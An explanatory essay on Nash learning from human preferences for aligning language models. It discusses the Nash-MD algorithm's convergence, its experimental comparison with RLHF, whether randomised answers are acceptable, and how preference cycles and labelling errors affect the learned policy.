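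Maximising a fixed reward is a standard problem, but in a game the best policy can change whenever the opponent does. Policies trained against each other can therefore circle the solution without converging. Many classical methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the solution, and storing hundreds of copies of a language model to form that average is impractical.

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm, Nash-MD, that trains one model against a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The blend is formed by mixing the logarithms of their probabilities, so the algorithm needs no past versions of the policy. They prove that the latest policy itself converges, with a KL divergence from the solution of at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. With τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps.

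The proof covers policies stored as a table of exact probabilities. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. On a summarisation task judged by a large language model, the best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF policy 60% of the time. Pure self-play lost narrowly to the same RLHF policy, and a policy trained only against the reference model lost to it 85% of the time, so the choice of training opponent matters a great deal. Munos and colleagues say that the experiments were not meant to show that either approach is superior. Nash-MD relies on a preference model and RLHF on a reward model, and a full comparison would have to account for the quality of both models.

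The General Preference Model reduces the computation needed to compare several sampled responses. A developer can run the model once on each response, rather than once on each pair, and then compute all the win probabilities with simple arithmetic.

### Do people want answers by lottery?

A policy that answers at random may give two users different advice on the same question. In the Condorcet paradox, the lottery is fair before the draw, but whichever answer is drawn, two thirds of people would have preferred the same other answer.

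Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that always giving the same response is also arbitrary. When preferences cycle evenly, small chance differences in training decide which response gets the highest reward, and the policy then gives everyone that response. Language models already vary their answers, and Nash learning needs a lottery only when no Condorcet winner exists. Their colour experiment shows that training can produce an even split, but it doesn't test whether users would want one.

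A response that sets out all three views may often be better than the lottery. If most people prefer it to each view on its own, it is the Condorcet winner and no lottery is needed. This works for questions of opinion but doesn't help someone who asked for a single recommendation.

### Is a cycle a preference or a mistake?

The most serious objection to models that can represent any preference is that they can also represent any error. Liu and colleagues assume that each judge has a consistent ranking, because they think nobody could align a model with even one person whose preferences were cyclic. They also argue that people's imperfect rationality further strengthens the case for modelling pairs directly. That doesn't follow, because if a person's cycle is a mistake, a model that reproduces it has learned the mistake.

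Nash learning can amplify a labelling error. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Judges prefer A to C 60% of the time, but a labelling fault lowers the recorded figure to 49%. With the true figure, A is the Condorcet winner and the policy always gives it. With the faulty figure, the solution is 49% A, 1% B and 49% C, so an error on one pair makes the policy give the worst response almost half the time. A penalty for departing from a uniform reference model, with τ = 0.1, changes the mix to 61% A, 11% B and 28% C. A fitted reward would still put A well ahead, because it averages over all of A's comparisons.

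Munos and colleagues correctly note that in their example of three nearly equal camps, the Nash solution changes smoothly where the reward-maximising policy jumps. But without a penalty, the Nash solution itself jumps when a cycle first appears.

The objection is much weaker when a cycle comes from disagreement among people whose own rankings are consistent. The voters in the Condorcet paradox have made no mistake to correct, and any single ranking overrules two thirds of them on at least one pair. The lottery at least treats the three views alike.

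Fitting a single reward is also not a principled way to correct people's mistakes. It removes every cycle, genuine or not, and which response ranks highest can depend on which pairs judges compared most. It would be better to go back to the judges. Developers could collect repeated labels to check whether a narrow majority, such as the 51% for C over A, is real. If one person's choices form a circle, developers could show that person all three responses together and ask again. Tversky's students didn't realise that their choices were intransitive, and some might have changed them if they had.
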